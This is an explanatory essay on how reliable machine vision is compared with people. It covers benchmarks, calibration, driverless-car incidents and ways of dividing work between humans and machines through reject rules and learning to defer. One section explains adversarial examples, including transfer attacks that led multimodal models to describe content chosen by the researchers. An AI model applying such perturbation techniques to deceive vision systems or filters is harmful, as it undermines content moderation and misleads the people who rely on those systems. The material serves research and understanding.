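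Borji (2021) added in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that many ObjectNet pictures are hard for people too, and that the same ones tend to be hard for both people and networks. This is compatible with the 95%, because listing the objects in a scene is a different task from naming one object cut out of it. The loss of 40 to 45 points therefore overstates the networks' weakness, but Borji agreed that the weakness was real.

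Training on more varied pictures has since closed much of the gap. OpenAI's CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%. In 2025, *LAION-C* introduced new distortions because the usual ones were probably already in the web data used to train models. The best models matched or beat the best human observers even on the new distortions. But these were artificial distortions of everyday objects, so the result offers little assurance about X-rays from a new hospital, few of which are on the web.

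### Changes too small to see

All these failures came from pictures that someone might plausibly take. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues produced failures deliberately. They took pictures that the 2012 Toronto network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a label of their choice. The altered pictures looked the same to a person, but the network labelled one after another "ostrich". The researchers called such pictures *adversarial examples*.

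Random changes are far less effective than changes chosen to fool a network. When random noise made handwritten digits barely readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Chosen changes about a sixteenth that size made it wrong every time. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with different designs or training images, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

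*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation. Take a program that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 inputs, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Suppose the weights are a mix of positive and negative, with an average size of 0.01, and an attacker can change each input by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

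The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score in the same direction, by 0.0001 on average, and the pushes add up:

shift in score = change per input × average weight size × number of inputs = 0.01 × 0.01 × 30,000 = 3.

If the program turns a score *s* into a probability with the common formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), a score of −2 gives "dog" a probability of 12%, and adding 3 to the score raises that probability to 73%. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √30,000, or 0.02.

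Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this sum for the same trick to work. They used backpropagation to find how the error would change with each pixel, instead of each weight, and moved every pixel one step in the direction that increased the error. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way. Each step was a quarter of the range from white to black, which is easy to see, but people could still read the digits without difficulty. Training on altered digits as well cut that error rate to 17.9%.

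The trick works, but the explanation for it is doubtful for deep networks. A network like Toronto's behaves as a simple sum only within small regions of the space of possible pictures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction.

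Another explanation, proposed by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that the faint patterns, though people don't notice them, are real clues to the labels throughout the training pictures. They altered pictures until a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on these pictures with the wrong labels. The new network still labelled many ordinary pictures correctly, so the faint patterns must have carried useful information. On this view, adversarial examples exploit a network's reliance on these patterns, which would also explain why different networks fail on the same examples.

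The weakness has outlasted more than a decade of work on defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats it as something that needs explaining. Multimodal models have it too. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues altered pictures using models they could inspect, then gave the pictures to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, three OpenAI models that they could not inspect. They reported that more than 90% of the attacks made the models describe something the researchers had chosen. OpenAI has since replaced those models, so the figure may not apply to its current ones.

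How much this matters depends on who supplies the pictures. People mailing letters have little reason to alter an envelope so that a machine misreads the address, but someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter has a strong reason to alter it.

### Confident and wrong

All these errors would be easier to manage if the system reported low confidence when it made them. *Calibration* is how closely a system's reported confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is right on about 80% of the pictures for which it reports 80% confidence.

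To measure calibration, researchers group a network's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy).

Suppose a network's average confidence is 90% on 600 pictures, of which it gets 80% right, and 60% on another 400, of which it gets 55% right. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pictures in each group: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

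In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On a test with 100 kinds of object, a small network of a 1990s design was about as confident as it was accurate. A 110-layer network was far too confident, with a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points.

The measure of error used in training helps to explain why a network can be too confident about new pictures. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. It is 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 0.01 when *p* is 99%, so a large network can keep lowering its training error by becoming more confident about pictures it already labels correctly. It is then about as confident about new pictures, though it labels a smaller share of them correctly.

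As a simple remedy, Guo and colleagues divided all the network's scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. If "dog" scores 4 and "cat" scores 2, and there are no other labels, "dog" gets 88%. Dividing both scores by 2 reduces that to 73%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For one network on ImageNet, the method cut the calibration error from 5.5 points to 1.9.

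The right number to divide by depends on the pictures used to choose it, so the correction can fail on different kinds of pictures. Zech and colleagues found that networks trained at one hospital were badly calibrated at another. A network trained where a third of patients have pneumonia will overestimate the risk where only one in a hundred does.

Networks also gave confident labels to images that people could not recognise as anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images, altered them at random, kept the ones that a network labelled most confidently, and repeated this for thousands of rounds. The final images were static and abstract patterns, but the network labelled many of them as familiar things, such as a starfish or a baseball, with more than 99% confidence.

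The network had no label for patterns that contained no object. It had also trained only on photographs of things on its list, so training had never penalised it for confidently labelling a picture of anything else. A pattern of red stitching could raise the score for "baseball" even with no ball in the picture.

Raising the threshold doesn't reliably remove such errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues' network misread the altered digits, its average confidence was 97.6%.

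Some later image networks are much better calibrated, but multimodal models have a new form of the problem, because users often have to ask them how sure they are. Weihao Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that the confidence these models stated often differed widely from their accuracy. Models that worked with the image as part of their reasoning were consistently better calibrated. Before relying on a model's "90% sure", a user would need to check how often such answers are right on labelled pictures from the same job.

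## Which early errors have disappeared, and which remain?

Researchers rarely test old and new vision software on the same pictures, partly because old software often stops running on new computers. Murlidaran and Eckstein were able to compare nine models from 2017 to 2025 in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) because they had been collecting results since 2019. Each model described 200 pictures. The four oldest combined a convolutional network, which found the objects, with a second network that wrote the description. The other five were multimodal models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

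Half of the pictures were a random sample from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Ten research assistants took the other half from films, choosing frames that raised questions about what people were doing and why. Twenty people described each picture, and another 50 voted for the best description, which became the reference. Software then converted every description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close each was to the reference. To show how much people vary, Murlidaran and Eckstein also scored the four most popular and four least popular of the remaining human descriptions.

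The older models' descriptions did about as well as the least popular human ones on everyday scenes, but much worse on film frames. The 2017 model described a frame of a boy laughing and yelping as a nurse gives him an injection as "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man". The multimodal models' descriptions came close to the best human ones on both kinds of picture. The film frames might have been in their training data, but the models did about as well on 100 pictures that the researchers had never posted online.

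### Five kinds of error

Murlidaran and Eckstein looked for five kinds of error. An object counted as relevant if the standard description mentioned it.

- **Detection:** the model missed a relevant object. The 2017 model overlooked a flashlight.
- **Recognition:** it saw an object but misidentified it. The 2017 model took a doorway for a mirror, and an early Gemini took a wall lamp for a second gun.
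- **Hallucination:** it mentioned something that wasn't there, such as a frisbee.
- **Scene understanding:** it recognised a relevant object but left it out of the description.
- **Spatial dependence:** it relied on different parts of the picture from people.

The last kind required a separate test. The researchers covered a third of each picture with a black patch, in each of three positions, and collected new descriptions from people and models. If covering one part changes a description a lot, the description must have depended on that part. In one film frame, a woman looks back as people flee a burning town. When one part of the frame was covered, people wrote only about a woman on a busy street, so they had evidently learned about the fire from that part. The researchers counted an error when a model's pattern of changes across the three positions matched the human pattern much less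 closely than one person's usually matched another's.

The first four kinds of error had almost vanished by the time of the multimodal models. Spatial dependence errors persisted, becoming less common on film frames but hardly changing on everyday scenes. They also did the least damage. Average similarity to the standard was 0.71 for descriptions with no error, 0.56 for those with a spatial dependence error and 0.38 for those with an invented object.

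The study's measurement of the remaining error is its least reliable. It depends on a correlation between two sets of three numbers, and a small change in one number can greatly change such a correlation. The error is also not always a mistake, since two people can work out that a town is on fire from different parts of a picture.

The evidence that the other four errors have disappeared is stronger, but it has limits. The software that scored the descriptions came from Google and OpenAI, which also made the five multimodal models. Murlidaran and Eckstein checked its scores against human ratings, but only for sentences by three of the older models. The study's 200 pictures are far too few to reveal rare errors such as Google's gorilla label. The study also didn't compare results across groups of people, which NIST did for face recognition.

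### Puzzles for children

On a different set of tests, all from 2026, the same kind of model seems almost unable to see. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of these tests, BabyVision, with 22 kinds of puzzle chosen from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. The puzzles need few words and little general knowledge. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model must say which item goes into which bin. Gemini 3 Pro got the newspaper right but swapped the other two, apparently because it switched lines at a crossing.

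In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on a 388-question test, with 49.7% right. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. On a 20-question version, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average three-year-old but about 20 points worse than the average six-year-old. The children all came from one school and the adults all had degrees, so these averages don't represent the public, but correcting for that couldn't plausibly close the 44-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the adults. The models had particular trouble counting the blocks in a stack where some blocks hide others. The best score on these questions was 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes.

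The gap was even wider on ActiveVision. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026, *An Exam for Active Observers*) designed this test so that no short description of a picture could contain the answer. A typical task shows a long rope that loops over itself many times, with labelled points along it. The viewer starts at a green "S", follows the rope to its other end and lists the labels in order. Other tasks involve counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, or finding which of many pairs of shapes differ slightly.

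Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions and took about half a minute on each. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. With so few questions, its true success rate could be from about 6% to 19%, still far below the human average.

Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest improved its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold. At the lowest setting, it did no better with the picture than without it.

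The wrong answers followed patterns. The models counted too few things, and the shortfall grew as the picture became more crowded. They usually missed differences between two panels, and on some settings GPT-5.5 answered "none" almost every time. When tracing a rope, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. Occasional slips that added up would not explain this, because a program that chose the right strand at 90% of crossings would get past ten crossings 35% of the time, and its failures would be spread along the rope.

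### Rings and clock hands

The newest of these tests, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), dates from November and contains 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three reviewers had independently answered correctly. One question asks how many rings in a picture are exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 56, 78 and 121 in three tries.

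GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of eight models, 65.6% overall, but only 27.5% on counting. Both figures overstate its reliability for someone who asks once and acts on the answer, because a question counted as solved if any of three tries was right. If the model never got the same question right twice, it could have been right on as few as 21.9% of individual tries overall.

Some questions, though, may be harder than the test's name suggests. Reviewers had one minute per question, so anyone who counted the 106 rings one by one had to find nearly two a second. Reviewers could also zoom in on the original picture, whereas some models received a resized one.

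Models still often misread analogue clocks, even though a clock face has few parts. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reports that the best model read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Telling the time requires judging the angles of two hands and knowing which is which, so a small error in seeing can produce a large error in the answer. For example, a program that confuses the hands reads 3:40 as about 8:18.

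### Describing is not counting

Models can fail in these ways and still produce the excellent descriptions that Murlidaran and Eckstein collected, because the two kinds of task have different requirements. Suppose a film frame shows 12 people running from a fire. A model can describe it very well after detecting the flames, the running and a few of the people, but to count the people it has to find all 12. If it finds each person 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find everyone in 54% of such pictures. In a crowd of 40, it will find everyone only 13% of the time. Its description would be just as good, since a one-sentence description doesn't need to give the exact number.

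The instructions in the description study widened this difference. The multimodal models were asked for a one-sentence best guess at what was happening, without objects that didn't help to explain the scene. A model could therefore leave out whatever it was unsure of. ActiveVision, by contrast, gives no credit for an answer of 11 when the correct answer is 12.

Describing also lets a model fill in unclear details from what it knows about similar scenes, but that knowledge is a handicap when a picture is unusual. One HumanSightBench picture has a jagged speech bubble containing the misspelling "cirto". Su and colleagues showed it to four leading models three times each, and all 12 answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". Models that counted three stripes on a four-striped Adidas logo made the same kind of mistake.

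Chen and colleagues also propose that models turn shapes into words and lose the details that words can't capture. When Gemini 3 Pro had to find the missing piece of a pattern, for example, it described each candidate as having a "shoulder" or a "narrow neck" and chose the wrong one. This evidence is suggestive, but a model's written reasoning may not match what the network computed. If words were the whole problem, models that can answer by drawing should do better. But when Chen and colleagues asked three image-generating models to draw their solutions, none drew a single correct route through a maze. These were different models from the ones that answered in words, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the difficulty begins before the model puts anything into words.

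The way researchers select questions can also exaggerate the gap. Su and colleagues kept only questions that people could answer and that models had not already mastered. If a model correctly answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions that people find easy, and a researcher discards those 9,500, the model scores zero on the remaining 500, much as ViT-3B did on the ImageNet pictures that reviewers had picked from its mistakes. Su and colleagues warn readers not to convert 65.6% into a success rate on everyday questions, and nobody can do so because the paper doesn't report how many questions they removed or which models they used to decide.

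This objection doesn't apply to BabyVision or ActiveVision, whose designers didn't discard questions for being too easy for models. But Zhang and colleagues designed tasks that a single look can't solve. Their 10.6% figure measures how well a model scans, traces and compares, and most requests people make about photographs need much less of all three.

A general ranking can hide such weaknesses. The Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 and reported that it came second in Vision Arena, a public leaderboard for models that interpret images (Alibaba, 2026). On HumanSightBench's counting questions, the model scored 22.9% in three tries.

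### How fast the scores rise

BabyVision scores rose quickly. Chen and colleagues had scored an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL, at 22.2%. Alibaba Cloud lists scores of 52.3% and 43.3% for its successor, Qwen3.5, probably with and without the ability to run code. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, published scores for several models that could write and run Python programs while they worked. Such a program might enlarge part of a picture or search a maze for a route. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 90.5%, less than four points below the adults' average. Kimi listed its own new model, K3, at 85.7%, behind two American rivals, so it doesn't seem to have chosen the figures to make its own model look good.

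Zhang and colleagues tested three of the same models that month, both with and without code:

| | BabyVision, with code | ActiveVision, without code | ActiveVision, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| People, unaided | 94.1% | 96.1% | – |

The other two columns show that the improvement in the first didn't carry over to a new test of similar skills. The first column alone would therefore give the misleading impression that machines had nearly caught up with adults at basic perception.

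One likely reason is that code works better on the cleaner pictures typical of children's puzzles than on ActiveVision's pictures, which imitate photographs. In one ActiveVision maze made of hedges, a program written by Claude mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and drew a route through it. Claude then looked at the drawing and approved it. A person would have spotted the mistake at a glance, but Claude had written the program because it couldn't see the route, so it couldn't reliably check the result. These attempts also took the models 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per question.

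Training may also explain some of the rise. BabyVision's questions had been public since January, and Chen and colleagues had also put together 1,400 practice examples of the same kinds, so developers who wanted a better score knew which skills to work on. This needn't be cheating, since a model that learns to follow tangled lines has gained a real skill. But a high score on a well-known test is weaker evidence about a new task than the same score on a test that developers haven't seen. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of basic visual skills, no model in the July comparison scored above 59.7%.

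OpenAI's scores on HumanSightBench rose sharply within a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in use by July, solved 37.2% of the questions, and the later GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6%. The score on line tracing tripled from 28% to 84%, though there were only 25 such questions, and the score on counting rose from 10.7% to 27.5%. The real improvement may be smaller. If Su and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen out easy questions, they removed questions it could answer, which lowered its score more than GPT-6 Astra's. That would also help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a smaller developer.

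Errors in tracing lines seem to be disappearing, as earlier errors involving frisbees and doorways did, but counting many similar things remains unreliable. Anyone using these results to choose a system should check which model each figure describes, because a score from January 2026 was a poor guide to the best systems available by July.

### Driverless cars and closed roads

Driving tests vision under much harsher conditions than any puzzle, and machines now do it on a large scale. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's experimental cars, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers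 would have been over the same distance.

Waymo has a stake in that figure, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, so their record doesn't show that a program could drive as safely from photographs alone.

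The same cars made mistakes that few human drivers would make. In the autumn of 2026, several drove into a freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. On 11 November the state barred its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

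These may not have been vision errors, though the distinction matters little to a passenger. A car could detect every cone and patrol car correctly and still respond wrongly, much as Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg but failed to predict her path.

None of these incidents would appear in a count of injury crashes. They are among the very improbable situations that Licklider assigned to people in 1960. If one confused driver enters a closed road, the next driver probably won't, but cars that run the same software are likely to misjudge the same closure in the same way until someone corrects the software or takes them off the road.

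## How should a task be divided between a person and a machine?

Waymo took the driver out of the car. Most organisations that process images have more options, because they can give a machine some of the images, or one stage of the work, and leave the rest to people. Engineers and psychologists have proposed several ways to choose, some of them much older than the vision systems they can now be tried on.

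### Giving the task to whoever does it better

In the oldest method, a designer breaks a job into functions and assigns each one to people or machines, depending on which perform it better. The usual starting point is a list of eleven statements that Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951, although they meant it as general guidance for planning research. De Winter and Dodou (2011) report in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that a 1997 review found practitioners still used the list or some variant of it more than any other technique. Researchers still study the list, and in *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) examined how to divide a physical task between a person and a robot.

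By this method, the US Postal Service should have left handwriting to its typists, since almost any of them would have read it better than its software did in early 1997. But a machine that cheap, with typists as backup, can be the right choice for reading an envelope even if a person would read it better.

The 2014 ImageNet comparison shows another gap in the method. Following it would mean giving every picture to the practised annotator, even the dog breeds, although choosing whichever of the annotator and the machine was right on each picture would have cut the error rate to 2.0%.

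In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. He accepted that the facts in the various lists were correct. But he argued that if designers describe a person's work in terms that also fit a machine, they might as well use a machine, so the method ends up removing people from the system. Jordan saw the two as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible. The history of machine vision partly supports him. People and networks failed on the same photographs for different reasons, which is why combining them can help. On some narrow tasks, though, machines replaced people, as Google's network did in reading house numbers, with about the same accuracy.

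Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the question of "who does what". The initials stand for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that automating one function changes the rest of the job, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

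Evidence from machine vision supports this objection better than any of the others. Software took over the easy envelopes and left the typists in Salt Lake City with harder ones, and Uber's test operator had to watch a machine drive instead of driving. A designer who had measured typists on ordinary mail, or drivers at driving, would have known little about how they would perform after the change.

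Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together". Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, came closer to a specification with an "Un-Fitts list" of what people and machines each need from the other. For instance, machines need people to repair their categories when they meet something that doesn't fit, such as the strange blob that fitted none of Galaxy Zoo's questions. But de Winter and Dodou complain, with some justice, that theories of this kind give designers no way to decide whether to automate a particular function, and are hard to disprove.

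A list of abilities also goes out of date, as Fitts and colleagues expected. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and, through a crowdsourcing site, 2,948 people in 103 countries whether people or machines were now better at each of the eleven abilities on the list. The respondents thought machines had overtaken people at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns and long-term memory, three of the six abilities that the 1951 list had credited to people.

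This was a survey of opinion, and it is hard to say whether the opinion about patterns was right. By 2015 networks could match a practised person on ImageNet's labels, yet the best models of 2026 still often miscount similar objects. "Perceiving patterns" covers both tasks, so the entry is too broad to be much use to a designer, whether it is right or wrong.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that should explain the allocations designers have already made, not as a tool for making new ones. They judge it against six criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and how well it describes real systems, and conclude that it meets them all. They think it captures a regular pattern in which people automate a function when a machine outperforms a person at it, counting speed and cost as well as precision. They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated much of the later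 criticism of the list. Its ten psychologists doubted that people could take over from a complex machine that broke down, and warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand.

If cost counts as performance, the postal program is no longer an exception. But the theory then amounts to little more than the claim that people automate what is worth automating, and a designer still has to find out what that is. In 1962 Fitts himself wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list". He also argued that if nobody could build a machine to match people at some function, this only showed how little psychologists understood about how people perform it. But engineers later built programs that recognise faces without first finding out how people do it.

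### Degrees of automation

Read literally, the list assigns each function entirely to the person or to the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats automation as a matter of degree, and the degree can differ between four stages of the same task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. For decisions, the paper uses a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 3 it narrows the options to a few, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving anyone.

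Matching faces is a useful example because the same software can work at very different levels:

| Stage | Unlocking a phone | Searching for a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The phone takes a picture | An investigator chooses a picture |
| Analysing it | Software compares the face with the owner's | Software compares the face with every face in a database |
| Deciding | Software applies a threshold | Software lists 50 candidates, and the investigator picks one or none |
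| Acting | The phone unlocks | Police question someone |

The phone's decision is at or near level 10, and the police search is at level 3. Laying out the stages shows where a person could catch a mistake. A false match unlocks the phone without anyone checking it, whereas an investigator can still reject the wrong faces in a police search. Testing the software alone would therefore show how reliable the phone is, but not how reliable the search is.

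The scale is less helpful for judging whether a person can use the authority that a design gives them. Uber's operator could take over at any moment, so the design gave her a good deal of control, but she was hardly watching the road. Parasuraman and his colleagues knew that automation changes what people do. They wanted designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by its effects on the person, such as workload and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

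It is doubtful that designers can predict those effects from the model. In a reply to another researcher's comments on such models, Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which people controlled complex industrial processes. They reported that the field's models had been of little use in predicting performance. They were describing their own line of research, and control rooms differ from photo albums, but their experience is a good reason to test an arrangement with real users before relying on it.

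### When to refer a case

A designer can also divide the work image by image, so that the machine keeps the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for rejecting doubtful cases in a 1957 paper on recognising printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed how a system's errors fall as it rejects more cases. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule that a case should go to a person when the expected loss from the machine's answer is at least as great as the penalty for handing the case over.

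That cost has two parts, since somebody has to pay for the person's time and the person may also be wrong. Let *e* be the machine's chance of error on this image, *h* the person's error rate, *L* the cost of an error and *k* the cost of a check. The expected costs are

- *e* × *L* if the machine decides;
- *k* + *h* × *L* if a person decides.

A person should therefore get the case when *eL* > *k* + *hL*. Dividing by *L* gives

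*e* > *h* + *k* ÷ *L*.

Suppose an error costs $50, having a person check an image costs $1, and people are wrong on 2% of images. Sending an image to a person then costs an average of $1 + 0.02 × $50 = $2. Accepting the machine's answer costs more than $2 on average when its chance of error is above 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, so every image on which its confidence is below 96% goes to a person.

If an error cost 5, the threshold would drop to 78%. If it cost 500, the threshold would rise to 97.8%. The threshold could never pass 98%, however high the cost, because a person who is wrong on 2% of images can't improve on a machine that is wrong on fewer.

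Suppose also that the machine is 99% confident on 9,000 images and 80% confident on another 1,000, and that both figures are accurate:

| | Errors | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see everything | 200 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Machine decides everything | 290 | 0 | 14,500 |
| People see cases below 96% | 110 | 1,000 | 6,500 |

People are more accurate than this machine overall, so someone using the comparison method would choose the first row. That option costs three times as much as the last and leaves nearly twice as many errors. The postal service's routing worked on the same principle.

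Some organisations have a fixed number of checkers and can't add more, even when extra checks would be worth the cost. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out which cases those checkers should see when the question is yes or no. If the machine gives an image a 70% chance of containing a face, it will answer "yes" and be wrong 30% of the time, so a perfect checker prevents 0.3 errors on average. A check prevents the most errors when the probability is 50%, so to get as many answers right as possible, checkers should start there and work outwards in both directions until their time runs out. They then check the cases between two thresholds, one below 50% and one above. Each further check prevents fewer errors on average than the one before. The calculation assumes that people never err and that the machine's probabilities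 are accurate.

### When the confidence is wrong

Accurate probabilities are hard to obtain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the exact knowledge Chow's rule requires cannot be obtained in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that estimating the probabilities is especially difficult with deep networks.

Suppose the machine in the example still reports 99% confidence on the 9,000 images but is right on only 95% of them. The rule leaves all 9,000 with the machine, which now gets 450 of them wrong. The total cost is 24,500, so referral now costs more than having people look at every image. People wouldn't notice these errors in their daily work, because they see only the other 1,000 images.

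*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, however, that the machine's confidence only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. So if a machine is overconfident but ranks the images correctly from doubtful to safe, a designer can fix the rule by testing the machine on labelled images and moving the threshold to the point where its accuracy reaches 96%. Google chose its threshold for house numbers in a similar way.

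If a person reviews only the answers that fall below a confidence threshold, no threshold will help when the wrong answers are among the most confident. Networks made such errors when they misread altered digits or labelled static as familiar objects, so a person would see few of those images.

### Modelling the person as well

The example also treats people as equally reliable on every image, which they aren't. Suppose the machine is 80% confident about a terrier's breed, and people get such breeds wrong 40% of the time. A rule that assumes a fixed human error rate of 2% sends the terrier to a person, who is twice as likely as the machine to get it wrong. But an ant on a stem, which people misidentify only 1% of the time, should go to a person even if the machine is 90% confident. Methods for *learning to defer* estimate both error rates for each image. In the version that *Density-Ratio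 Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes, the machine hands over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a set amount.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the approach from Chow to a 2018 paper by David Madras and colleagues, which considered what happens after the machine declines to answer, and then to a training method that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020. Each of the training examples in Mozannar and Sontag's method consists of an image, its correct label and the answer a person gave. The network has an extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels, and training reduces this error:

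error = −ln *p*(correct label) − ln *p*(defer), where the last term counts only if the person was right.

Training therefore always raises the score of the correct label, and it also raises the score of "defer" on images that the person got right. On a new image, the network refers the case to the person if "defer" scores at least as high as every label. Given enough data, this leads to the best possible rule, which is to refer a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right.

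Most tests of learning to defer have used simulated people. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without advice from an AI system. The task was to decide whether each of 14 conditions was present in each X-ray.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
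| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with the AI's advice | 92.3% |
| Learning to defer: AI or radiologists | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer: AI, radiologists, or radiologists with advice | 97.5% |

The ordinary method did no better than the AI alone. With a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's advice, the method removed more than two-thirds of the errors and referred 38.2% of the questions.

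The router, the program that decided who should answer, did just as well when its only input was the name of the condition. It had in effect learned a small Fitts list with measured entries, which assigned each condition to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with advice. Because such a router refers the same conditions to a radiologist on every X-ray, a radiologist would still have to open every image, so the 38.2% is a poor guide to how much time the hospital would save.

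The 97.5% calls for some caution because it was the best result among 40 combinations of router and input. Different radiologists had also read different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into those of one imaginary reader. Oddly, the ordinary method gained nothing, though it too could have sorted the questions by condition. The researchers suspect that it overfitted such a small collection. On two larger collections, where they simulated the AI and its advice, the ordinary method beat both the AI and the radiologists, and the version with advice again did better.

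People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the earlier example, a rise in the human error rate from 2% to 6% would double the cost of referral to 4 and lower the threshold to 92%.

Mou and colleagues trained a system to follow such changes using how far the person was into a session and whether their recent answers had been right. They tested it with simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real workers labelling small photographs. For one worker, whose accuracy dropped sharply about three-fifths of the way through, the system kept more of the later images for the machine and raised the joint accuracy of person and machine from 90.4% to 93.7%. Replaying that worker's real answers produced a similar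 gain, though there were only 200 of them. Most of the benefit came from learning how accuracy usually changes during a session, since withholding information about whether recent answers were right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points.

The system learns whether the person was right only when it refers a case to them. If it stops referring cases to a tired person, it can't detect that the person has recovered. If it underrates the person, it also removes the human check that might have exposed the machine's errors. Mou and colleagues therefore want experts to be able to override it. They also warn that employers could use a running record of someone's mistakes to monitor them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the method to several experts, incomplete records of their answers and workload sharing.

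### What average accuracy leaves out

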